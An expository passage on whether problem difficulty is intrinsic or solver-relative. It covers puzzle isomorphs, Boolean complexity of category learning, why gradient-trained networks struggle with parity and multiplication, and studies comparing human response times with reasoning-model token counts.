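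Solving a puzzle does not immediately help people solve an isomorph, a puzzle with the same underlying structure. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) trained people on a move problem and then gave them change problems. The training made no difference on the first attempt but helped by the third. What people said about the puzzles afterwards had no simple relation to how well they did.

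### Number scrabble

In number scrabble, two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9, and nobody can choose a number that has already gone. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Beginners usually have to do several sums before each move. The game becomes much easier if one arranges the numbers like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

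Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. Number scrabble is therefore the same game as tic-tac-toe. Suppose a player holds 2, 6 and 8 and the opponent has taken 5. The player threatens to win with 7 (2 + 6 + 7 = 15) or 1 (6 + 8 + 1 = 15), and the opponent cannot block both. On the grid, this is the familiar position where one player holds three corners.

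A computer program could translate between the games with a table of nine entries, so a measure such as Kt would give them nearly the same difficulty. A beginner, however, would have to discover the grid first, and most of the difficulty of number scrabble may lie in that discovery. Someone who thinks difficulty is intrinsic might say that people have simply failed to notice the easy method, but the method is easy only for a solver that already has the translation.

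Halford and colleagues make a similar point in their reply to Sweller, who had argued that isomorphs share the same relational complexity even when one is much harder. They compare two questions. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? What is x if x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6? If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1, the questions have the same structure and the same answer, 4, which is Wednesday.

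People who know some algebra can solve the equation in small steps they have already learned: 5 − 2 = 3, 3 − 1 = 2 and 6 − 2 = 4. Nobody teaches a routine for the question about days, so people have to plan one, which requires keeping several relations in mind at once. Halford and colleagues conclude that the two questions differ in relational complexity because people solve them in different ways. This keeps the theory consistent with the isomorph experiments, but it also means that a question's formal structure alone does not determine its relational complexity.

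### Learning categories

The experiments on isomorphs keep a problem's structure and change its wording, while studies of category learning keep the same objects and change the rule that people have to discover. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a set of experiments that used eight objects, one for each combination of color (black or white), shape (triangle or square) and size (large or small).

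The experimenters put four of the eight objects in one category and four in the other. A participant saw one object at a time, guessed its category and learned the right answer. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many follow the same kind of rule with the features swapped, such as "all black objects" and "all large objects". Grouping these together leaves six types.

| Type | Example of a category |
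|---|---|
| I | Black objects |
| II | Black triangles and white squares |
| III | Large black objects and small triangles |
| IV | Objects with at least two of these features: black, triangular, large |
| V | Black objects, but with the large white triangle in place of the large black one |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of these features: black, triangular, large |

People learned Type I fastest and Type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder, and about equally so, and Type VI was the hardest. In Type VI, changing any one feature of an object moves it to the other category, so knowing one or two features doesn't help identify the category.

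In 2000 Jacob Feldman proposed an explanation based on description length. A Boolean formula defines a category by joining features with "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of features in it, counting repeats. The Boolean complexity of a category is the length of its shortest formula. For example, "(black and triangular) or (not black and not triangular)" defines Type II and has a length of 4. Feldman tested people on a larger collection of categories and found that difficulty increased with Boolean complexity.

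Feldman's lengths for the original six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the human order exactly. But Feldman's method does not always find the shortest formula, and later researchers found shorter ones. Type III has a formula of length 4: "(large and black) or (not large and triangular)". That makes it as complex as Type II, although people find Type III harder. This weakens the original result, which seemed to strongly support intrinsic difficulty because the calculation uses only the rule.

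The lengths also depend on which words the formulas may use. If we add "either-or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true, Type VI becomes "black either-or triangular either-or large", with a length of 3 instead of 10.

| Type | Order of difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Shortest formula with and, or, not | Shortest formula when either-or is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
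| II | Second | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | Third, tied | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | Third, tied | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | Third, tied | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | Hardest | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With the larger vocabulary, the formula for Type VI is shorter than those for Types III and IV, so formula length no longer predicts what people find hard. The six categories are logically the same in every column. This is a small-scale version of the reference machine problem, and it matters more here because the formulas are so short that a difference of a few mentions is enough to change their order.

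One could choose the vocabulary that best fits people's results. In 2016 Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman compared many vocabularies with records of people learning categories, and found that some fitted much better than others. A vocabulary chosen this way may reflect how people represent rules. But a measure based on it describes difficulty for people, and another solver might need a different vocabulary.

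Even for people, the order of difficulty depends on the objects being classified. In 1996 Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri used colour patches that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. People find it hard to attend to just one of these properties, whereas they can easily consider a triangle's colour apart from its size. Type II was no longer the second easiest to learn with these patches, although its formula was the same.

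## What networks trained by gradient descent find hard to learn

In Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's experiments, people had the most trouble with Type VI, where an object's category depends on whether it has an odd number of three particular features. This is a small case of parity, the task of determining whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Neural networks can fail to learn larger parities, although a program that solves equations learns them quickly.

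A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent trains it by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error on a batch of examples, then adjusting all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Training repeats this update thousands or millions of times.

A trained network may fail at a task because no setting of its parameters gives the right answers, because training does not find a setting that would, or because the training data contained nothing similar. A test score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

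### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer all positions in the text collect information from other positions at the same time. This parallel design makes training fast, but it limits how many steps of a calculation the model can do one after another before it produces a token.

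Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this limit into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the number of ones among its inputs is at least, or at most, a certain number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming it stores each number with about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

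Horn satisfiability, in which each clause has at most one variable without a "not", probably lies outside TC0. An ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time by repeatedly filling in the variables whose values are forced. But unless TC0 and P are the same class, no transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve every instance. This limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so it does not rule out success on a short formula.

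Parity is in TC0. For four bits, the first layer needs four gates, which test whether the number of ones is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3 and at most 3. An input with an odd number of ones passes three of these tests and one with an even number passes two, so one more gate can give the answer. Longer inputs need more gates but no more layers. The theorem therefore does not explain why networks have trouble with parity.

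It also does not cover a model that writes a chain of thought. The model reads its own earlier tokens, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. Hazra and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that T such steps let a transformer compute anything a circuit of T gates can, so a polynomial number of steps is enough for any problem in P. In their own tests, DeepSeek R1 was almost always right on Horn satisfiability, but this only weakly supports the theory because the formulas were small.

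All these results concern whether suitable parameters exist. Training still has to find them.

### Learning a hidden parity

Suppose each example is a string of 50 random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are ones. The learner has to find the subset. Each example gives an XORSAT equation. With four bits, for instance, the input 1011 and the label 1 mean that s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 (mod 2), where each s is 1 if that bit is in the subset and 0 if it isn't.

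Gaussian elimination can therefore find the hidden subset. Regardless of the subset's size, it needs about 50 examples, plus a few more if some are redundant, and on the order of 50³ = 125,000 steps.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer on random parities. The network was wide enough to represent any parity of its inputs, but its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as they added input bits. At around 30 bits, it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

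Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the hidden subset is bits 1 and 2, and the learner guesses bits 1 and 3, the guess is right whenever bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is half the time. A guess that includes 24 of 25 hidden bits scores 50%, the same as a guess that includes none. Because the score doesn't show how close a wrong guess is, a learner that relies on it may have to try every subset. With 50 bits there are 19,600 subsets of three and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ subsets of 25.

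### The statistical-query argument

A similar argument applies to a network in training, although it does not usually guess one parity at a time. In 1998 Michael Kearns described learners that never see single examples and can only make statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. A gradient calculated over a large batch of examples is an average of this kind.

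Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain why such averages reveal little about a parity. Any one query can have a detectable correlation with at most about 1/τ² of the possible parities. A learner that makes T queries to find a hidden subset of k bits among n must therefore satisfy:

T/τ² ≥ constant × n^k

With a tolerance of 0.01, one query can test for at most about 10,000 subsets. This limit hardly matters for subsets of three, since there are only 19,600 of them, but for subsets of 25 the learner needs more than ten billion queries.

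Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a similar result directly for gradients. They asked how much the gradient would change if the hidden subset were a different one. For d input bits, the variance is at most

G²/2^d

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. At 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is hidden. The bound holds for any architecture, and a deeper or wider network is unlikely to help.

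The theorem covers all architectures, but it does not establish the intrinsic view because it applies only to one way of training. It does not cover elimination, which uses examples one at a time instead of averaging them.

The difficulty also belongs to the whole family of parities, not to any single one. A programmer who knows the subset of input bits can set the network's parameters to compute its parity before training starts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that researchers had already trained a suitable network to compute the parity of all the input bits.

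Gradient descent can learn parities if it updates the parameters after every example and starts from a suitable network. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, built a starting network for which this training imitates any chosen polynomial-time learning algorithm, including one that learns parities. With large batches and slightly noisy gradients, no starting network makes it possible to learn random parities in a polynomial number of updates. The construction has no obvious practical use, but it shows that the limit comes from averaging gradients over many examples, and that the starting parameters are part of the solver.

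### Wrong labels

Elimination's advantage depends on correct labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a set of 50 examples has only about an 8% chance of being free of errors, and one false equation can make the whole solution wrong. With 50 bits, a solver can repeat elimination on new sets of examples and check each answer on further examples, where the right subset matches about 95% of the labels and a wrong one about half. But with 1,000 bits, the chance of an error-free set is less than 1 in 10²².

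In noisy parity, each label is the parity of the same small subset of k out of n bits, but some labels are wrong. Researchers believe that the number of steps any algorithm needs to find the subset grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k. Cryptographers have based several encryption schemes on this belief, but nobody has proved it. If it is right, noisy parity is a much better candidate for intrinsic difficulty than parity with perfect labels.

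Noise affects gradient descent less than it affects elimination, because gradient descent averages over many examples. Barak and colleagues report that their networks still learned parities when a constant fraction of the labels was wrong. A noiseless parity of 25 bits is therefore easier than a noisy parity of three bits for a solver that can only run elimination once, but harder for a network trained in the usual way.

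### How networks find small subsets

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including small transformers, to find subsets of two, three or four bits among 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network and training conditions in their main results, at least five of 25 runs succeeded with some step size. Successful runs took at most 100,000 updates. The number of updates grew roughly as the statistical-query argument predicts, though faster for longer inputs.

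The networks typically stayed at chance for most of the training and then improved suddenly. Random guessing can also produce a sudden improvement, but it sometimes succeeds early, and no network did so in a million runs with one set-up. The time a network took to improve also depended heavily on its initial parameters and hardly at all on which examples it received.

Barak and colleagues found that the network makes gradual progress that its accuracy does not show. An untrained network computes something closer to a majority vote of the bits than to a parity, and a majority vote is slightly correlated with small parities. The gradient therefore differs slightly for the bits in the hidden subset. The difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With 50 bits, ignoring constants, that is 2,500 examples for a subset of three and 125,000 for a subset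 of four. Repeated updates amplify the difference until the network's answers change.

### Functions that networks learn in stages

The number of relevant bits does not settle how hard a function is to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden variables, each equal to +1 or −1:

f = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

g = z₁z₂z₃z₄

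A product of such variables is a parity, because it is negative exactly when an odd number of them are negative. So g is a parity of four bits, and f is the sum of g and three smaller parities.

The formula for f is longer, yet a network learns f much faster. The term z₁ alone correlates strongly with the label, so training finds z₁ first. Once the network uses z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. In g, no group of fewer than four variables correlates with the label, so the network has to find all four together.

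A function's leap complexity is the largest number of new variables a network must learn at once when it learns the terms in the best order. It is 1 for f and 4 for g. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with a leap of L takes about d^(L−1) updates for d input variables, or about d when L is 1. With 100 variables, f would take on the order of 100 updates and g on the order of a million. They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure.

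In one experiment, a function that depended on 14 of 100 variables had four terms, which introduced one, four, four and five new variables. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before each new group of variables.

Like the intrinsic measures based on description length, leap complexity depends only on the function. But it ranks f and g in the opposite order from formula length, because it measures how hard a function is to find by gradient descent. Adding the term z₁z₂ to g would reduce its leap from 4 to 2, and the predicted training time from about d³ updates to about d.

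### Tasks that require looking at everything

Leap complexity assumes that the inputs are independent random values, which is rarely true of text. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for transformers that works with other inputs. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token appears, give any useful information about the answer.

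The main example is a graph of 2n points joined by lines, which form either one large loop or two separate loops of n points each. The task is to decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 of the lines look the same in both cases, so a learner has to consider at least n lines to learn anything about the answer, and the globality degree is therefore at least n.

A program can solve this task by starting at one point and following the lines. With 14 points, it finishes in a few steps. But a transformer with ten million parameters failed to learn the 14-point task in 100,000 updates, each with 512 new examples. The training needed by models with 25 million and 85 million parameters also rose steeply with the number of points.

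Transformers did better on random networks with 24 points and 24 lines, where one passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates. But further tests suggested it was using shortcuts, such as counting the lines that met at each point. The loops remove this clue, because every point in a loop has exactly two lines. A high score on the random networks is therefore weak evidence that the model can trace a path.

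The 2024 paper conjectures that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. It proves that training fails on a variant with three loops, under technical assumptions about the starting parameters and the training. The conjecture also assumes that the input doesn't indicate which parts are relevant. If the input format marked the relevant bits of a parity, a transformer could probably learn it.

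### Showing the steps during training

Some tasks with a high globality degree become learnable when the training examples include intermediate steps. Suppose the hidden subset has 16 of 50 bits, which leaves about 4.9 trillion possible subsets. One can calculate the parity in 15 steps, each combining two input bits or earlier results. If the examples show the value after each step, the learner only has to find which two earlier values produced it. There are at most 2,016 pairs at each step, or about 30,000 in total.

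In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Kim and Suzuki prove that a transformer can learn parity efficiently when it works through intermediate steps in a chain of thought.

A model that can write intermediate text still fails to learn the loop task if it receives feedback only on its final answer, as Abbe, Bengio and colleagues showed by extending their theorem about loops. Training succeeds when the examples show useful steps, such as the next point along a loop. The researchers also got models to handle longer inputs than those in training by designing steps that each build on the previous state. Models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. For addition, one format extended the range from 10 digits to 18 and another from 4 to 26.

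A model may also reuse a skill from a different task. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) begins with the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's switches between the two letters an even number of times, which is true exactly when the first and last letters match. A small transformer that had learned this could also find the parity of a whole string, without further training, by applying the same comparison repeatedly. That parity is easier to learn than the problems above because every letter counts, so there is no hidden subset to find.

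In Chollet's terms, showing the intermediate steps lowers a task's generalization difficulty, although the function stays the same.

### Two explanations of why multiplication is hard

Language models of the GPT-4 generation often failed to multiply two four-digit numbers without a calculator. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studied this failure in small transformers trained from scratch on about 80,000 examples. A two-layer model got less than 1% of the products entirely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. A 12-layer model did no better.

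Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer architecture with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the written steps of long multiplication, which for 12 × 34 are 48, 360 and their sum, 408. After each round of training, the researchers removed a few tokens of these steps, until only the question and answer remained. The final model multiplied correctly in every test without writing any steps.

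The architecture could therefore compute the answer in one pass, but ordinary training had not produced the right parameters. The model trained that way learned the digits at both ends but never the four middle ones, from the thousands place to the millions place. The units digit depends on one product of two digits, while the thousands digit depends on four such products and on carries from six others.

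Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not teach the model to combine information from so many positions. To test this, they trained another two-layer model without written steps but required it to predict the running sum at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% with ordinary fine-tuning. That weakens their claim that a larger model does not help, although the two experiments used different set-ups.

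Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distant connections come from writing the numbers in a row and asking a transformer for the answer, not from multiplication itself. Wei instead arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid contains four ones. Adding along its diagonals gives 1, 2 and 1, starting from the units. Carrying then gives 1001, which is 9.

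Each step involves only neighbouring cells, so Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to update every cell from its immediate surroundings. The network trained on numbers of two to six bits and, when applied repeatedly, gave correct products in every test up to 4,096 bits.

This is strong evidence that the distance between digits depends on how the problem is presented. It is weaker evidence for Wei's further claim that multiplication "was never as hard as people thought", because the designer had supplied a large part of the solution. The grid already contains the product of every pair of digits, and training showed the network the correct next state at every step. The network also received a signal for whether each cell was odd or even, which is much of the information needed for carrying. The remaining computation was still large, since a grid for 4,096-bit numbers has more than 33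 million cells and the network updated it about 4,100 times.

### How often the training data contain the task

A language model can also do badly at a simple procedure because the procedure was rare in its training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives examples, including ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png", while a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". The programs that decode the two ciphers differ in one number, so measures such as Kt give the ciphers almost the same difficulty.

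GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was much better at decoding the shift of 13 than the other cipher. People often use this shift online, under the name rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 also did better when the hidden message was a likely sentence than when it was an unlikely string of words. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can count how often each cipher appeared. Unlike the other cipher, rot-13 restores the original text when applied twice, so a model that confuses encoding with decoding would still decode it correctly.

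In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model that wrote long chains of thought. It was far better than earlier models at uncommon versions of tasks, but it still did better on likely messages and used fewer reasoning tokens for them. Both models are now old, so these results show that such effects can occur but not how large they are in current models.

Small networks give cleaner evidence because researchers know exactly what the training data contained. Wei trained five other networks, including transformers, on the same grids of two- to six-bit numbers. All five learned to predict the next state of a grid perfectly, but their accuracy on complete multiplications fell to zero for numbers longer than those in training. According to Wei, one reason is that a transformer spreads its attention differently over a larger grid. The 321-parameter network had not seen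 longer numbers either, but it could still multiply them because it applies the same local rule to every cell, whatever the size of the grid.

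## Comparing people and models item by item

GPT-4 decoded rot-13 much better than a nearly identical cipher, but we can't tell from its scores alone whether people would also find rot-13 easier. Researchers compare difficulty orderings directly by giving people and models the same questions, or items, and measuring how closely the results agree.

### Success and effort

Some studies compare success by correlating the percentage of people who answer each item correctly with the percentage of correct answers from a group of models or from repeated runs of one model. Others compare effort, usually by correlating the average time people take on each item with the number of reasoning tokens a model writes. A model's running time would be a poor substitute for token counts because it depends on the hardware, as the neuroscientist Andrea de Varda explains in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

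Correlations ignore differences in overall score. If a model scores exactly 20 percentage points higher than people on every item, the correlation is still 1. These studies therefore test whether solvers order the items similarly by difficulty, even if their scores differ.

A high correlation may come from item length. People need more time to read a long question, and a model may write more because it repeats parts of the question. Researchers can correct for this with a partial correlation, which removes the part of each measure that length predicts and then correlates what remains.

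A low correlation can mislead too. If a model answers 98 of 100 items correctly, only its two errors give any evidence of which items are hard for it, however much people's results vary. This ceiling effect becomes more common as models improve. Guessing causes problems when scores are low. A solver that guesses on a two-choice test will be right about half the time, so scores of 45% on one item and 55% on another may differ only by luck.

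### Response times and reasoning tokens

The best-known comparison of effort is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2025. The full study covers seven tasks:

- arithmetic written in numerals
- arithmetic written in words
- syllogisms
- judging whether statements are logically consistent
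- relational reasoning, such as inferring that Tom is smarter than Stan
- intuitive judgements about causes in short stories
- the coloured grids of Chollet's ARC.

The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers repeated the analysis with five other models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between people's times and R1's token counts within a task averaged 0.57. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89. At a correlation of 0.57, one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other, so people and R1 agreed on much of the ordering of items but far from all of it.

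Across the seven tasks, the correlation between the averages for people and models was 0.97. Arithmetic took both the least effort, and the ARC grids took the most. But with only seven points, these two extremes strongly influence the correlation. The tasks are also not a random sample of what people and models can do. Adding one task with the opposite pattern, such as counting zeros in a grid, could lower the correlation considerably.

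Even so, the result is some of the strongest evidence for a shared ordering of difficulty, because developers rewarded reasoning models for correct answers, not for taking longer where people do.

### Three objections and the replies

Dujmović (2026) objected that similar behaviour does not imply similar mechanisms, just as a bird and a car do not necessarily move in the same way because both take longer to travel farther. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming a shared mechanism. They held that people and models match at the level of what a rational solver would do, and that more evidence is needed to explain why.

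The objection does little to weaken the view that difficulty is intrinsic to the task. That view predicts that solvers with different mechanisms will agree on which items are hard, so agreement between people and models is stronger evidence for it if they reason in different ways.

Y. Hu (2026) questioned whether reasoning tokens measure thinking. A chain of thought may help a model produce its later text without faithfully recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that people's spoken accounts of their reasoning are not transparent either. Davidson points out that the length of a chain can track difficulty even if its content is unfaithful. De Varda told MIT News that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct.

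This reply justifies using token counts as a measure only where they track difficulty, and they may not do so everywhere. *Performative Thinking?*, a study of transformers trained from scratch on worked derivations, calls the correlation between chain-of-thought length and problem complexity "brittle".

Vankov and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning-effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains of thought for questions as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that token counts may reflect wordiness learned in training rather than the work a problem requires. De Varda and colleagues replied that trivial questions show only the minimum a model writes, and that token counts still rise from that minimum as problems become more complex.

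Hu and Wang tested this reply with pairs of arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether they require carrying a digit. For example, 47 + 38 requires carrying and 42 + 36 does not, although the questions are equally long. They also compared addition with subtraction, two numbers with three, and one-digit with two-digit numbers. Across two formats and three effort settings, the two models produced more tokens on the harder kind of problem in 47 of 48 comparisons.

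Carrying slowed people down significantly when the problems were in numerals, but not when they were in words. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, also wrote significantly more tokens when numeral problems required carrying. Question length does not explain the extra tokens, because carrying does not make a question longer. The arithmetic of carrying is the same in both formats, so the weaker effect with words must have something to do with how people read or process them.

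### Does the match depend on training?

People and models may also agree on which problems are hard because of how the models are trained. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people probably write longer explanations of problems they find hard. The models would then match people's ranking even if other solvers ranked the problems differently.

An experiment on distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's written reasoning, counts against a simple version of this explanation. Hu and Wang report that the imitating models kept the long chains of thought, but their average correlation with people's times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Copying long reasoning was therefore not enough to produce the match. The original models had also learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers.

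The result is also hard to explain on the intrinsic view, because agreement with people fell by almost half when the training changed, even though the tasks stayed the same.

Hu and Wang also asked whether a model matches people better when it has more room to reason. They gave six of the seven tasks, all except ARC, to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. Neither the correlations nor the number of tokens changed much. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting acts as an upper limit and that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems. That is plausible, but because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, the experiment cannot show what a larger change would do. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

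### Choosing the best explanation

In the original tasks, a model might recognise a hard problem from its form. For example, some types of syllogism are harder than others, and a model could learn to write more for those types. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used a task with no such formal clues. The task was abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for what one has observed.

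In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. According to the answer key, it was the phone.

Arthur gave 160 such items to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Item length correlated at 0.67 with the time people took, so a comparison that didn't correct for length could be misleading. With that correction, all seven reasoning models still wrote more tokens on the items that took people longer, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55.

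DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training for reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that training for reasoning improved the match.

Some of the disagreement between people and models came from random variation in the models' output. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, sampled with some randomness, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single run can understate how much two solvers agree.

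People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur argues that this is evidence against memorisation, since models that had memorised the answers should have got nearly everything right.

The shared errors are weaker evidence of shared difficulty. With two choices, 47.8% is about what guessing would give, and it could also mean that both answers were reasonable. For example, if Alec had jumped up in front of everyone, the performers might have had to pretend that this was part of the act. When the answer key is debatable, people and models can both be marked wrong without finding the item hard for the same reason.

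### Judging offensive posts

Davidson avoided the problem of doubtful answer keys by using a task with no correct answers. 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and decided which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

A choice should be easy if one post contains a racist slur and the other contains nothing offensive. If both contain the same slur, the solver has to consider other details, such as the topic and the replies. People took about 31% longer on these pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. Solvers also had trouble with nearly balanced options in the Melbourne experiments, where people did worse on route problems when the length limit was close to the shortest possible route.

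The correlation depended on how Davidson grouped the data. For single decisions, it was 0.15 to 0.19, so a model's token count accounted for less than 4% of the variation in people's times, which also reflect reading speed, distraction and many other things. When Davidson averaged the results for each of the 28 combinations of language in the two posts, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

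Averaging removes much of the noise, but it also changes what the correlation measures. The higher figure shows that the kinds of pair that take people more effort also tend to take models more effort. It does not show that this holds among pairs of the same kind. The models also differed from one another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the most when both posts contained a generic insult, while Grok 4 wrote a lot when both posts insulted white people.

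### Invented words

People's effort and models' effort do not match on every task. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used invented words that look Italian but have no established meaning. In one item, the solver decides whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In a second experiment, the solver sees an invented word and chooses between two real ones. Sixty people took part in each experiment.

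People split almost evenly on some items and broadly agreed on others. How much an item divided people was a stable property of the item, because largely the same items were divisive in random halves of the participants. But the number of tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote had no consistent relation to how difficult people found an item.

Chen and colleagues suggest that one cause may be how models receive text. A reader can notice any group of letters in a word, but a model receives tokens, whose boundaries depend on how often strings of letters occur in text. GPT-4o, another model in the study, receives "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", which preserves a real Italian ending that means "small". It receives "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which helps much. A person can therefore find clues in an item that the model does not get.

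The two reasoning models may also have been guessing much of the time. Each model answered every item three times, and random guessing between two answers would give the same answer all three times on 25% of items. o4-mini did so on only 16% to 32% of items, depending on the experiment and the prompt. R1 was somewhat more consistent, at 32% to 52%. When a solver is close to guessing, the number of tokens it writes may not reflect the difficulty of the item. The experiments show that the match in effort between people and models has a limit, but they are poor evidence that the models have their own stable difficulty ordering for invented words.

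### Effort on failed attempts

People and models can take longer on the same items and still spend their effort differently when they fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same item and found that models wrote more tokens when they were wrong, while people spent less time.

Response time is an uncertain measure of difficulty because people who are stuck may give up or answer hastily. If many people give up on an item early, its average time may be short even though few could solve it. Token counts have the opposite problem, since a model that is stuck may keep generating tokens until it reaches a wrong answer, which raises the average.

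### Different orderings

Comparisons of success have produced more evidence of disagreement. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, an early large study by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (Nature, 2024), tested several generations of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and compared the results with estimates of how difficult people find each item.

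The models did better on items that people find easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Success on hard items therefore did not mean they were reliable on easy ones. People tend to assume that it does, because someone who can reliably add eight-digit numbers will seldom get 23 + 45 wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but the study shows that a clear overall correlation can coexist with failures that would be very strange in a person.

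The difficulty order of two whole tasks can also be the reverse for models of what economists expected for people, as it was for addition and counting zeros in *Artificial Effort*. Tokens may again be part of the reason, since one token can contain several digits, whereas a person sees each digit separately. If so, the difficulty comes partly from the form in which the model receives the grid.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li and colleagues studied more than 20 models using questions from subjects such as medicine and mathematics. As the models grew larger, they converged on what the researchers call a machine consensus about which questions are difficult, rather than moving closer to students' results.

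Language models have similar architectures and learn from much of the same text, so this consensus may only reflect shared biases, as with the learners that all used the same six rules about oatmeal. It therefore does not establish the questions' intrinsic difficulty.

### Recognising what people find hard

Li and colleagues also asked models to estimate how difficult questions would be for students, which is a different ability from solving them. An experienced teacher can predict which fraction problems pupils will get wrong without finding any of them hard. A model might likewise identify the questions students find hard while solving them easily itself. It might also have trouble with the same questions as students but be unable to predict which ones students find hard.

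The models were not good at estimating how hard questions are for students. Strong performance on the questions often made their estimates worse, because they had trouble simulating what a weaker student would not know. Telling a model to answer as a student of a certain level did not solve the problem. The models were also bad at predicting which questions they would get wrong themselves.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* found that readouts of models' internal activity closely matched human difficulty ratings, which seems to conflict with these results. But a readout is a small program that researchers train on examples with known ratings, so it can pick out information that the model does not use when asked for an estimate. Across the 60 models tested, readouts for human ratings worked better in larger models. Shifting a model's internal activity towards "easier" also improved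 its answers, which suggests that the information affects the model's behaviour.

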